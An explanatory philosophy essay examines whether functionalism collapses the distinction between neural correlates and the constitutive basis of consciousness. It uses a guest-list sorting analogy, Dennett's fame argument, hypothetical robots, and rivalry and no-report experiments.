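# Does the Difference Between a Correlate and a Constitutive Basis of Consciousness Survive Functionalism?

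## Correlates, constitution, functionalism and grain

Suppose a scientist scans several thousand people, some awake, some in deep sleep and some under anaesthetic, and finds one brain process that is present whenever they are conscious and absent whenever they are not. That process might be what consciousness is, or it might only accompany consciousness as a reliable cause or side effect. A *correlate* of consciousness is a property that occurs together with consciousness in the systems people have studied, whatever the reason. A *constitutive basis* is the property that being conscious consists in. The scientist has found a correlate, but scanning another thousand people would not help much to show whether it is also the constitutive basis, because the scans would look the same either way.

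Functionalism complicates the distinction between a correlate and a constitutive basis. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, not its material. Working out what happens to the distinction on that view requires half a dozen technical terms, which are easier to learn from a simpler example than the brain. The example used here is putting a guest list into alphabetical order.

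"Consciousness" in this debate means phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to taste coffee or feel the sting of a paper cut. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from access consciousness, which is information that a system can use globally to reason, report or act. They think that AI systems may already have some access consciousness, and they leave open whether those systems have subjective experience.

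### What a neural correlate is

*What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2000) gives the definition that most of the field uses. A neural correlate is a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where each state of the system is sufficient, under certain conditions C, for the corresponding state of consciousness.

A correlate of an experience must be sufficient for it, but need not be necessary. Two separate brain systems might each be enough for pain, in which case neither would be necessary for it, but both would deserve to be called correlates. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, adds that requiring necessity would rule out conscious machines by definition, along with silicon replacements for damaged brain tissue.

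Chalmers requires the system to be "minimal", meaning that no proper part of it is sufficient by itself, because the state of the whole brain is also sufficient for any experience. Fink imagines an opera-goer who hears a chord, sees a red dress and aches from the uncomfortable chairs. One total brain state is sufficient for all three experiences, so it doesn't explain any one of them in particular.

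If a piece of temporal cortex were cut out, put in a jar and set to exactly the state that goes with seeing a face, almost nobody would think the jar contained an experience of a face. Chalmers therefore uses the conditions C to require the correlation to hold only in a brain that works normally. The conditions allow unusual sights and sounds and limited electrical or magnetic stimulation, but not lesions or other changes to the brain's architecture. Chalmers calls the result a *core* correlate. A *total* correlate would also include all the background that the core needs to function.

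What is left after a scientist pares away everything irrelevant to consciousness is not necessarily consciousness itself. Imagine a laptop that sorts a guest list whenever somebody presses a certain key, and whose fan starts up every time. Fan noise is a good sign of sorting, but turning the fan by hand moves no names. Chalmers's conditions include that kind of interference, so the fan fails his definition. The key meets it, because sorting follows however the key is pressed and no smaller part of the keyboard would do. Yet pressing the key only causes the sorting and is not what sorting consists in. A definition based on sufficiency and smallness therefore lets in a dependable cause.

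Chalmers does suggest a further check, which is to stimulate whatever comes next in the chain and see whether the experience occurs without the candidate. But the definition allows several correlates for one experience, so even a clear result would not strictly disqualify the candidate. The conditions can also leave out something constitutive, because they hold the rest of the laptop fixed, including the processor, which is heavily involved in sorting. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argues that the minimal set of brain activity could be larger or smaller than the constitutive one.

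Chalmers lists as a "further question" whether a correlate explains consciousness. A definition in terms of correlation lets researchers with opposite theories look for the same thing.

Kozuch and Kriegel, in *Correlation, causation, constitution*, set out three hypotheses that would explain a perfect correlation between neural and conscious properties. The neural properties might be identical to the conscious ones, constitute them (roughly as a lump of clay constitutes a statue), or cause them. The correlate would be a constitutive basis on the first two hypotheses but not on the third. Kozuch and Kriegel think it quite plausible that all three make the same predictions. If so, the choice between them depends on considerations such as parsimony, which most favors identity, and modesty, which most favors causation.

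### Roles and realisers

Chalmers also suggests that a neural correlate may support consciousness largely because of its functional role in the brain, for instance in making information available for report and for the control of action. If its connections are damaged, the same tissue in the same state no longer plays that role. The suggestion points towards functionalism, and it would explain why the cortex in the jar is such a poor candidate for an experience.

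A *functional role* is a pattern of causal relations among inputs, internal states and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates it with a deliberately crude account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature is in pain while one of its states plays this role. Functionalists disagree about whether the description of the role should come from everyday knowledge of minds or from scientific psychology.

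The guest list also has internal states of this kind. One slow way to sort it, which programmers call bubble sort, is to go down the list comparing each name with the next, swap any pair that is in the wrong order, and start again from the top until a whole pass goes by without a swap. A clerk who does this with index cards can use a coin to keep track of whether the current pass has involved a swap. The coin starts each pass tails up, and the clerk turns it heads up at the first swap. If it shows heads at the end of the pass, the clerk turns it back to tails and goes again. If it shows tails, the list is sorted.

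In a laptop running bubble sort, a single bit of memory plays the same functional role as the coin. A swap sets the bit, and while it is set it causes another pass. The coin and the bit are the role's *realisers*, the physical states or mechanisms that play it in a given system. The role is *multiply realisable* because different realisers can play it, and it is *multiply realised* once a clerk and a laptop have both carried out the sort. Nobody would look for the essence of the "not finished yet" marker in the coin's metal, and functionalists likewise don't look for the essence of pain in whatever realises it. In humans the realiser might be the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. In a Martian it might be something in silicon.

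This does not mean that any material can fill any role. A coin works because it stays as the clerk left it, and a puff of smoke would not. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish multiple realisability from the much stronger idea that any material could fill a given role, and evidence for multiple realisability is not by itself evidence for the stronger idea.

They also complain, with some justice, that people confuse functionalism with one version of it, *computational functionalism*, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. A functionalist need not accept that view. She could hold that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and on the regulation of the body, and that a system which only processes data does not play that role.

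### Levels and grain

The clerk and the laptop do the same thing if we describe the sorting, but very different things if we describe the muscles and transistors. The vision scientist Marr (1982) made this kind of observation systematic by describing any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because the rules people expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods should not change the total, are the rules of addition. The middle level is how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it applies to them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

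For the guest list, the levels look like this:

| Marr's level | Question | Guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | What does the system compute, and why? | Names in any order go in, alphabetical order comes out |
| Representation and algorithm | By which procedure? | Bubble sort, or merge sort |
| Hardware implementation | On what machine? | A laptop, or a clerk with index cards and a coin |

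Despite its name, computational functionalism is usually a claim about Marr's middle level, the algorithm, and not about his "computational" level, which covers only what the system computes.

The levels are related by what philosophers call *supervenience*. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The complete facts about the laptop, down to the last voltage, determine which algorithm it is running, and the algorithm determines which function it computes. Neither step works in reverse. Somebody running bubble sort could be using a laptop or index cards, and an alphabetical list could have been produced by bubble sort or by some other algorithm.

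Showing that consciousness supervenes on some process is not enough to show that it consists in that process. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) points out, the "can" in the definition of supervenience comes in several strengths. By a law of physics, a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity, so each supervenes on the other, at least under the laws of nature, but neither consists in the other. Even a dualist, who thinks that mind and matter are distinct, can accept that under the actual laws of nature there is no mental difference without a physical one.

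Marr's levels differ in the *grain* of their descriptions, meaning how much detail each description keeps. A coarse-grained description keeps less detail than a fine-grained one. *Coarse-graining* turns a fine description into a coarse one by grouping together detailed states that count as the same for some purpose. Physicists do this when they give the temperature and pressure of a gas and ignore the positions of its molecules, since a vast number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature and pressure.

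Chandaria and colleagues formalise Marr's levels with two functions. The function g maps each state of the machine to a state of the algorithm, and h maps each state of the algorithm to a state at the top level. If two machine states s and s′ are identical, then g(s) = g(s′) and h(g(s)) = h(g(s′)), so the coarse description supervenes on the fine one. But g and h are both many-to-one, so g(s) = g(s′) does not imply that s = s′. Multiple realisability, at least in this modest sense, follows from the grouping alone and does not show whether consciousness itself can occur in more than one material.

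A coarse description can leave out a lot. Suppose a sorting program receives four guests in reverse alphabetical order, as Dora, Carl, Beth, Amir. Bubble sort in its simplest form makes twelve comparisons, in four passes of three, with the last pass only confirming that nothing is left to swap. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then interleaves the halves, makes four. Both produce Amir, Beth, Carl, Dora, so they are identical at the top level, but at the middle level bubble sort makes three times as many comparisons.

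There also need not be exactly three levels. A bubble sort that works up from the bottom of the list may or may not count as the same algorithm as one that works down, depending on who is asking. The host of the party only cares that the list is alphabetical. A programmer with a million names cares about the number of comparisons, and whoever pays the electricity bill cares about the machine. Chandaria and colleagues use five levels because they find existing theories of consciousness at those levels, but they acknowledge that the formalism allows ten or a hundred.

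For consciousness, the grouping must ignore all the differences that don't affect experience and no others. Chandaria and colleagues use the term *critical level* for the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. Behaviourists, who think that only inputs and outputs matter, place the critical level at the top of Marr's scheme. Computational functionalists place it at the level of the algorithm. Biological naturalists, who think that consciousness depends on some of the details of living tissue, place it at the bottom.

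### The collapse claim and the grain reply

The collapse claim is that, for a functionalist, a correlate described at the right level is the constitutive basis. If being conscious consists in having states that play certain roles, then a scientist who describes the correlate in terms of exactly those roles has described consciousness itself.

According to the grain reply, the distinction between a correlate and a constitutive basis survives functionalism because functionalism does not settle the right level of detail. Two functionalists can agree that consciousness consists in playing some functional role and still disagree about how much detail belongs to that role.

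## Dennett's "fame in the brain" and the argument that the correlate is consciousness

The best-known case for the collapse claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), he argued that the availability of information throughout the brain is consciousness, not a cause of it, much as fame is nothing more than having many people know and talk about you. He was commenting on a theory by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache.

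### The workspace model

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, begin with how much people can do unconsciously. In one of their experiments, participants had to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before that number appeared, the experimenters flashed another one between other images, so that the participants didn't notice it. The unseen number still sped up the answer, and it helped more the closer it was to the visible one. Measurements of brain activity also showed the motor cortex becoming active before the participants made their main response.

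Other tasks seem to require consciousness. In another group's experiment, the word GREEN or RED appeared just before a string of characters, and participants had to say whether the string was green or red. A mismatched word normally slows people down. When three quarters of the trials were mismatched, participants could learn to expect the opposite colour and became faster on mismatched trials than on matched ones, but only if they consciously saw the word. Unconscious information also seems to fade quickly. When an illusion makes an object look smaller than it is, people who reach for it at once still open their fingers to about the right width, but if they have to wait a moment, their grip starts to follow the illusion.

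Dehaene and Naccache argue that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or reading words, which work in parallel without consciousness. A network of neurons with long-distance connections, called the global workspace, can link these processors. It has no fixed location because different neurons join it from one moment to the next. When attention amplifies a processor's activity, that activity can start to circulate between the processor and the workspace. If it continues for about a tenth of a second or more, its information becomes available to processes for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Once the word GREEN is in the workspace, the processes that plan a response can use it to override a habitual response.

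Dehaene and Naccache say their field's task is to find the mental representations and brain states that accompany people's reports of being conscious, which are correlates. But they also postulate that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". They are right to call this a postulate, because none of these experiments shows that global availability and the conscious state are identical.

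### Fame and its aftermath

Dennett thinks many scientists accept the workspace model but then back away from its implications. They suppose that global availability must cause some further event, a sort of inner glow, and that this glow is the experience.

Dennett replies with a story about a novelist named Jim. On Tuesday the critics love Jim's first novel, *Time* has typeset a cover story about him and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim is not famous, because although everything that normally makes a person famous was in place, the normal effects never came. There is no hidden extra, such as an aura, that he narrowly missed. For Dennett, fame is the recognition and attention that a famous person gets, not the cause of it. He says the same of consciousness, and he thinks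 it makes no sense to suppose that information could be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of the usual consequences.

Taken literally, the comparison with fame would require small conscious observers inside the brain, so Dennett softens "fame" to "clout", meaning influence over what the brain and body do next. He compares people who still feel that something is missing to naive Americans who accept that a franc or a yen is worth what it can be exchanged for, but feel sure that a dollar has some real value on top of that. Economists will never explain this extra value, and they have no reason to believe in it.

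In practice, Dennett's argument means asking, "And then what happens?" If a scientist announces that consciousness is activity in a certain brain region, Dennett asks how that activity gives information its influence over memory, speech and action. The question is a good way to filter proposed correlates. Someone who kept asking it about the laptop key, which met Chalmers's definition of a correlate, would soon turn to the parts that do the sorting. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, complained that researchers who look for neural correlates study the causes of consciousness and pay little attention to its effects.

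Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, use much the same question to select experiments. They ask whether people use a piece of information, X, differently in a given mental process when they are aware of X. Experimenters often make people unaware of X by weakening or masking it, so any difference might come from poorer information about X rather than from the lack of awareness. Thorat and Chopra therefore concentrated on experiments that guard against this, for instance by comparing conditions in which people do equally well on a direct test of X. They found that awareness was most clearly linked to the control of attention, with narrower evidence linking it to people's evaluation of their own mental performance. People could still connect a simple feature with its location, and retrieve it, without awareness.

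That at least partly answers Dennett's question, but Thorat and Chopra do not think it shows what consciousness consists in. Stronger evidence about X might trigger a control process at the same point that people become aware of X. Awareness and the new use of X would then appear together, but this would not show that they shared a mechanism, let alone that the mechanism was consciousness.

Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, had answered some of Dennett's earlier comparisons, including one between consciousness and life. Anyone who explains how organisms reproduce, adapt and maintain themselves has explained life, and even the vitalists, who believed in a special life force, thought that these functions were what needed explaining. With consciousness, the dispute is over whether explaining the functions is enough. The comparison with fame is open to the same objection,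 since nobody thought there was more to fame than how the public behaves.

I think Chalmers is right that comparisons of this kind cannot establish functionalism.

The collapse claim takes functionalism for granted, so suppose that functionalism is true and that there is no inner glow. The remaining alternatives to global availability are then other functional properties, and Jim's story doesn't help us choose between them.

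### The collapse claim as an argument

The collapse claim rests on an argument with two premises, where a functional property is the property of having states that play a certain functional role:

1. Being conscious consists in having some functional property R. (This is functionalism.)
2. Researchers have found a functional property F that is present whenever people are conscious and absent whenever they are not.
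3. Therefore F is R.

The guest list example shows that the conclusion does not follow. Sorting is clearly functional, so the first premise is true of it. Suppose every laptop anyone has observed uses bubble sort. Bubble sort is then present whenever one of these laptops sorts a list and absent whenever it doesn't. By the same reasoning, sorting would be bubble sort, which is false because merge sort also sorts. A description can also be too coarse. If the lists always start out jumbled, names change places whenever a list is sorted, but they also change places when somebody shuffles it.

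The flaw is easy to miss because the letter R makes it look as if someone has already identified the property, when functionalists are committed only to there being such a property.

Even theorists who agree that availability is consciousness can disagree about R. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) points out that Dehaene treats entry into the workspace as all-or-nothing, while Dennett thinks that information can be more or less famous and that there is no single workspace for it to enter. The difference hardly matters for real fame, because if everybody in Norway knows a singer and nobody else does, we can call her famous or not as we please. But most people don't think it is up to us in that way whether somebody is in pain.

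Chalmers says that scientists have to justify an identity claim. Biologists can identify genes with DNA because they know what something must do to count as a gene, namely encode and transmit hereditary characteristics, and they can show that DNA does it. To justify identifying F with consciousness, a functionalist would need a similar account of what something must do to count as consciousness. Dennett offers one, since he thinks that global availability provides "the very competences that consciousness was supposed to enable". His account includes reporting, remembering, planning and overriding habits, and he says that no finite list would exhaust the effects of an experience. His example is a woman who reacts with alarm to one shade of yellow because a car of that colour once crashed into her. She would presumably still be conscious without that reaction, so some of the effects are optional,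 but he doesn't specify which.

Defenders of the collapse claim can try to close the gap with the phrase "at the right level". If they mean the level at which F turns out to be what consciousness consists in, the conclusion follows, but only because the premise already assumes it. Bubble sort, described at the right level, is likewise sorting if that level leaves out everything peculiar to bubble sort, but nobody could find that level without already knowing what sorting is.

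Alternatively, they might mean a level that one can identify independently, such as the level of the algorithm. The claim is then informative, but functionalism gives no reason to think that consciousness belongs at that level. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) explicitly leaves the choice of level, or grain, open, requiring only that it depend on the system's own dynamics and not on an outside interpreter. Its central result is that, once the grain is fixed, two systems with the same intrinsic structure at that grain also share the properties relevant to consciousness. Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a causally integrated whole, places consciousness at the scale at which integration is greatest. That rule would settle the choice of grain, but a functionalist is free to reject it.

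Dennett does not claim that functionalism tells us the right level of detail for describing the mind, either. He sums up functionalism with the proverb "handsome is as handsome does" and regards it as a general practice in science, which looks for the smallest set of properties that matter. For example, two cannonballs of equal mass and density follow the same path whether they are iron or gold. He says the idea that brain chemistry doesn't matter to the mind was a separate assumption, and that the evidence has gone against it. Neuromodulators, which are chemicals that diffuse through the brain, turned out to affect the computational roles of neurons, so functionalists have to include them. Dennett counts this in functionalism's favor, since the chemicals matter only because of what they do. That is reasonable, but it also means that functionalists learned the right level of detail from neurochemistry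 and not from functionalism.

### Three properties and four machines

Suppose that researchers have narrowed F down to three candidates:

- **Broadcast:** information reaches many processes at once.
- **Limited workspace:** information reaches many processes through a channel of limited capacity, and has to compete for a place in it.
- **Neuron-level organisation:** the parts of the system affect one another as neurons do in a human brain whose workspace is active. The description is loose enough to fit every healthy human brain.

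Anything with the neuron-level organisation has a limited workspace, and anything with a limited workspace broadcasts. All three properties are functional, since none depends on the material of the parts.

Suppose also that each one matches consciousness perfectly in humans. This assumption gives the collapse claim its best chance, though it may be false. Schwitzgebel notes that people may have a constant faint experience of their feet in their shoes that never gets broadcast, and that a speaker's wish to impress colleagues may shape a whole talk without being conscious.

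Here are four invented machines. In a burglar alarm, each sensor rings its own bell and shares nothing with the others. In a noticeboard robot, every processor sends every message to all the others, with no limit and no competition. In a bottleneck robot, which runs on ordinary computer chips, the processors compete for a small hub that passes on one message at a time. A silicon brain has an artificial part for each neuron of a human brain, with the same causal relations between the parts.

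| System | Broadcast | Limited workspace | Neuron-level organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, awake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person, under anaesthetic | No | No | No |
| Burglar alarm | No | No | No |
| Noticeboard robot | Yes | No | No |
| Bottleneck robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silicon brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each column also shows which robots a person with that view would count as conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is broadcast will count both. Someone who thinks it is a limited workspace will count only the bottleneck robot, and someone who thinks it is neuron-level organisation will count neither. All three have the same human data, and each could make the argument above with a different property in place of F. If the argument were valid, it would prove three conclusions that cannot all be true.

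The bottleneck robot is not far-fetched. Schwitzgebel recalls that in 2017 Dehaene and two colleagues argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. He says that anyone who doubts this cannot simply accept the most basic version of the workspace theory.

Chandaria and colleagues consider the workspace theory at two levels of description. One version is about the algorithm, and the other, which they constructed themselves, is about the causal structure of the machine that runs it. They also combine a range of theories with evidence about current language models. To show how much the assumptions matter, they give illustrative probabilities that such a model is conscious, which run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on how much weight they give each level of description and how they read the evidence.

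The difference can matter for human brains too. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, distinguish a strong version of a theory, which says the correlate constitutes experience, from a weak version, which treats the correlate only as a marker of it. Some supporters of Integrated Information Theory say that the cerebellum, the thalamus and large parts of the neocortex are not essential for any conscious experience. Michel and Lau argue that this claim comes from the strong version, so researchers with evidence only for the weak version are not entitled to it.

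### How far the match extends

Whether a correlate of consciousness is the same as its constitutive basis depends on how widely the correlate matches consciousness. The weakest kind of match holds in the systems researchers have sampled, so far mostly people. This is not enough to equate the correlate with the basis, because broadcast, limited workspace and neuron-level organisation all match consciousness in the sample but are three different properties.

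A stronger match would hold in every system that the laws of nature allow, including machines that nobody will ever build. If both robots are physically possible, at most one of the three properties can match consciousness this widely, because no two of them are present in exactly the same robots. Knowing which one did would let us judge correctly whether any real animal or machine is conscious.

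Even so, the matching property might not be the constitutive basis, because two functional properties could go together by law, as a metal's thermal and electrical conductivities do, and still be different. If physics ruled out the noticeboard robot, since sending information to many processes always used up a scarce resource and so forced messages to compete, broadcast and limited workspace would always occur together. A functionalist could still ask whether consciousness consists in the broadcasting alone or also requires the competition, though the answer would not affect any decision about a real system. Chalmers, who rejects the functionalist's starting point, thinks the connection between physical processes and experience is itself a fundamental law, so that a physically identical world without consciousness is at least coherent.

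The strongest match between a correlate and consciousness would hold in all possible systems, whatever the laws of nature. For a functionalist, this would collapse the distinction between correlate and constitutive basis as completely as anyone could reasonably want. A philosopher might object that two properties can necessarily coincide and still differ, as having three equal sides and having three equal angles do in triangles, but this objection would not change which systems, real or imaginary, count as conscious.

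It is hard to establish that consciousness and a limited workspace go together in all possible systems, because experiments sample only actual ones. A functionalist who believes that consciousness consists in having a limited workspace can infer this, but her inference assumes that the two are identical, so she can't use its conclusion as evidence for the identity.

### Is this just ordinary uncertainty?

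The collapse theorist has a good reply. Scientists don't yet know which functional theory is true, but this is ordinary scientific ignorance. People once disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or the motion of particles, and they didn't need a deep philosophical distinction between heat and its correlates to settle the question. On this view, the three candidates are competing theories, and once researchers know which is correct, there will be no further question about whether the property it identifies merely accompanies consciousness.

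Much of this is right. Functionalists don't have to account for anything left over once they have explained the functions, and experiments can test some of the differences between their theories. If researchers found information that reached many processes in the human brain without competing for a place, they could check whether people were aware of it. The result would help to distinguish theories based on broadcast from those based on a limited workspace.

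But the uncertainty is about which features are correlates and which are constitutive. Someone who wonders whether consciousness is broadcast or a limited workspace is wondering whether broadcast constitutes consciousness or only accompanies it in humans. Similarly, someone who thought that heat was the expansion of mercury would have mistaken a correlate for heat itself, even though everyone in the argument agreed that heat was physical.

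The uncertainty is also unusually hard to resolve, a difficulty Schwitzgebel calls the Problem of the Narrow Evidence Base. He asks what, apart from an argument from the concept of consciousness, would justify extending a finding about vertebrates to every possible system, even if information in all vertebrates were conscious if and only if it was in a global workspace. In humans, a working workspace always comes with neuron-level organisation, so experiments on humans cannot separate the two. The bottleneck robot does separate them, but all three theorists could agree about every measurement of the robot and still disagree about whether it was conscious. Asking the robot would not help, because if its speech processor is connected to the hub, even the theorist who thinks it feels nothing will expect it to say that it is aware.

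Schwitzgebel describes a more hopeful precedent in the history of the thermometer. The makers of the first thermometers had no better thermometer to check them against, and no good theory of temperature. They started with sensations of hot and cold, and noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter. They could then use the fluids to measure things too hot to touch. They could also use them to correct the sensations, since lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. By comparing many imperfect instruments, scientists eventually arrived at accurate ones and a sound theory. Some researchers hope to study consciousness in the same way, beginning with its correlates in adult humans. One candidate is trace conditioning, which is learning to associate two stimuli separated by a gap in time.

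This could well narrow the gap, especially for animals whose brains are fairly like ours. It works best in small steps, where old and new measures overlap. The bottleneck robot is a very large step, because it has a workspace like ours but little else in common with us. It would count as conscious on measures based on broadcast and competition but not on measures based on neuron-level organisation, and the human data used to calibrate them would fit both.

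## Binocular rivalry and the difference between a part, a cause and an effect

Hard cases arise within a single human brain as well as in robots. An experience usually has many correlates at once, and some of them may be its causes or effects rather than parts of it. Researchers know this problem best from binocular rivalry.

If a person's left eye sees only a face and the right eye sees only a house, the person sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness*, note that the changes are vivid and look much as if someone were swapping the pictures. But the light that reaches the eyes stays the same throughout, so brain activity that comes and goes with the experience of the face can't be a simple response to the picture.

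During rivalry, activity in many brain areas changes with what the viewer sees. Tong and colleagues (1998) scanned people during rivalry between a face and a house. A brain area that specialises in faces became more active when people saw the face, and one that specialises in places became more active when they saw the house. Paßler (2023), in *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, cites single-cell recordings in which only 20% of cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals, followed what the viewer saw. In the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, up to 90% did. Activity in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes also changes with what the viewer sees, whatever the pictures show.

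Kozuch and Kriegel argue that a match like the one Tong and colleagues found is weak evidence that the matching activity is the basis of the experience of the face, because some other system might match the experience equally well and be its real basis. They put more trust in mismatches. Zeki (1983) recorded from V1 while monkeys looked at a patchwork of coloured rectangles under red light. A tan rectangle still looks tan to humans in that light, and presumably to monkeys, but cells that respond most to red light fired more. If the basis of an experience has to represent what the experience represents, those cells are not the basis of seeing tan. Mismatches can rule out candidates this way, but they don't help to choose between several systems that all represent a face.

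Miller calls this the correlation/constitution distinction problem. Some correlates may be *upstream* of the experience and help cause it. Others may be *downstream*, caused by the experience or by whatever constitutes it. In rivalry, a process that settles which picture is seen would be upstream and a decision to press a button marked "face" would be downstream, but both would change in step with the experience.

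Timing sometimes shows that a correlate isn't part of the conscious experience. In one experiment that Paßler describes, a rise in certain fast brain rhythms predicted whether people would consciously see a barely visible picture, even when the rise came up to 50 milliseconds before the picture appeared. The rise can hardly have been part of seeing a picture that hadn't appeared yet. Miller's problem concerns the correlates that remain after researchers have removed easy cases like this one.

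### The Jenga tower

Miller compares these remaining correlates to a tower in Jenga, a game in which players pull out wooden blocks until the tower falls. Each block stands for one brain activity that correlates closely with a particular experience, such as seeing the face. The tower stands while the person has the experience and falls when the experience disappears or degrades. Yellow blocks are upstream, red blocks are constitutive and blue blocks are downstream, but nobody can see the colours.

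Chalmers's definition requires a minimal system, and the obvious way to find one is to switch off the correlates one at a time until the experience stops. Miller calls this *stepwise inhibition*. He imagines doing this with a future version of optogenetics, a technique that uses light to turn chosen neurons on or off.

An invented brain has just five blocks. G is a gate that passes signals on to A, B and C. These three constitute the experience of the face, and any two are enough for it. M stores the face in memory afterwards.

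An experimenter who doesn't know any of this switches off M, and the person still sees the face. She then switches off C, and the person still sees it, because A and B are enough. When she switches off A, the person stops seeing the face, so she turns A back on. The same happens with B, and with G, because A and B receive no signals without G. She concludes that the minimal set is G, A and B. But the experience consists in A, B and C, so she has included G, which is a cause of the experience, and left out C, which is part of it.

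Miller's first two obstacles are that the minimal set can include something that is not a constituent, like G, and can leave out a redundant constituent, like C. He thinks redundancy is highly probable, at least within a brain region. An experience may involve thousands or millions of neurons, and it would be surprising if all of them had to fire. The minimal set can also depend on the order of the experiment. If the experimenter had started with A, she would have ended up with G, B and C.

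Miller's other method is *isolated stimulation*. The experimenter switches off all five blocks but leaves on the background activity that keeps the person awake, then activates blocks directly. Activating G does nothing, because A, B and C are still off. Activating M also does nothing, but activating A and B together makes the face appear. This is progress, because she can now tell that G was only a cause.

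She still can't find the whole constitutive basis. While A and B are active, adding C changes nothing, and neither does adding M, so this test can't distinguish a redundant part from an effect. If she tried other pairs, she would find that A and C also produce the face, as do B and C. This is Miller's third obstacle, that several different sets may each be sufficient. The experiment shows what can constitute the experience, but not whether two of the blocks or all three constitute it when all three are active, as they ordinarily are.

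A more basic problem with isolated stimulation is that A and B might need working connections to the rest of the brain. They would then look like G, because activating them alone would produce nothing. Miller accepts this, and says only that the method "arguably" overcomes the first obstacle. Supporters of Integrated Information Theory would object to the whole set-up, because they think silent neurons contribute to an experience as much as active ones do. On their theory, adding or removing any element of the basis changes the experience at least slightly, so no element is redundant. Miller replies that experimenters could in principle test this by looking for an element they can remove without changing the experience.

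The philosopher Jakob Hohwy raised a different objection with Miller. If the face looks exactly the same with or without C, then adding C to A and B makes a "difference-without-a-difference", and knowing about C would explain nothing.

Miller answers that a difference that doesn't matter to consciousness can still matter to the science of consciousness. Researchers would like to know whether there is any redundancy, why it exists, and whether it depends on the number of neurons, their location or the order in which they fail. The answers would help to explain when an experience breaks down, much as similar answers would help to explain when a Jenga tower falls. He adds that the field is currently trying to identify the constituents of consciousness more than to explain how they work, and that redundant ones are still constituents.

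Miller is right about C as described so far. C is a spare, and the outcome depends on it once A has failed. A plane that can fly on any two of its three engines still has all three pushing it.

But he also allows for a more extreme case, in which C is part of the experience even though it can never substitute for A or B. C would then behave like M in every test. Hohwy's objection is much harder to answer here, especially for a functionalist. If C makes no difference to what causes the experience or to what the experience causes, a functionalist has no reason to call it a part. Miller's point that redundant constituents are still constituents doesn't help, because it assumes that C is a constituent.

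### Taking away the report

Researchers can't remove parts of a human brain one by one to see whether an experience survives, but they can remove some of its suspected effects, such as the participant's report, by changing the task. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* notes that earlier brain-imaging studies often found more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex during rivalry than during a "replay", in which the display itself changes to imitate the switches in perception. The extra activity may have had more to do with reporting the switches than with seeing them.

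Frässle and colleagues (2014) tested this by showing stripes moving left to one eye and stripes moving right to the other. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with the motion and then jump back. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that during rivalry, the drift follows the direction the person currently sees. The researchers first confirmed that these eye movements agreed with people's reports. They then scanned people during rivalry and replay, both while they reported the switches and while they only watched. The frontal cortex was more active in rivalry than in replay when people reported, but this difference almost disappeared when they only watched. The researchers concluded in the study's title that frontal activity relates to "introspection and action but not to perception".

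Paßler argues that the title's claim is too strong, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose frontal activity has three components: E, which partly constitutes the experience; R, the activity of reporting; and D, the extra effort of deciding when to report during rivalry, which may be a harder decision than during replay.

| | Rivalry | Replay | Rivalry minus replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | E + R + D | E + R | D |
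| Only watching | E | E | 0 |

The difference falls from D to zero when people stop reporting, much as Frässle and colleagues found, even though the frontal cortex in this example contains part of the experience throughout. E cancels out because people have nearly the same experience in rivalry and replay. R also cancels out because they report in both, so the difference doesn't reflect reporting itself. Real brain activity doesn't add up this neatly, but the example shows that the data are compatible with frontal constituents.

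Paßler draws the smaller conclusion that the extra frontal activity that accompanied reporting can't be what the experience consists in, because people's experience stayed roughly the same whether or not they reported it. This excludes a pattern of activity, but not a whole region. Later studies give similar grounds for excluding the P3b, which had been a leading candidate in workspace theory. This electrical response, which occurs about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, is consistently absent when people don't have to report, although some researchers still dispute what follows from that.

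Removing the report may leave other effects of an experience in place. A viewer with nothing to do may still think about whichever picture is visible, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the "bored monkey" problem. Block wants experiments that remove this thinking too, and he thinks Brascamp and colleagues managed it. They showed each eye a cloud of moving dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. People easily noticed the switches of rivalry when the two clouds had different colours. When the colours were the same, people detected the switches at close to chance level, and the accompanying frontal activity was negligible. Block infers that the frontal cortex is involved in noticing changes in experience, not in having the experience.

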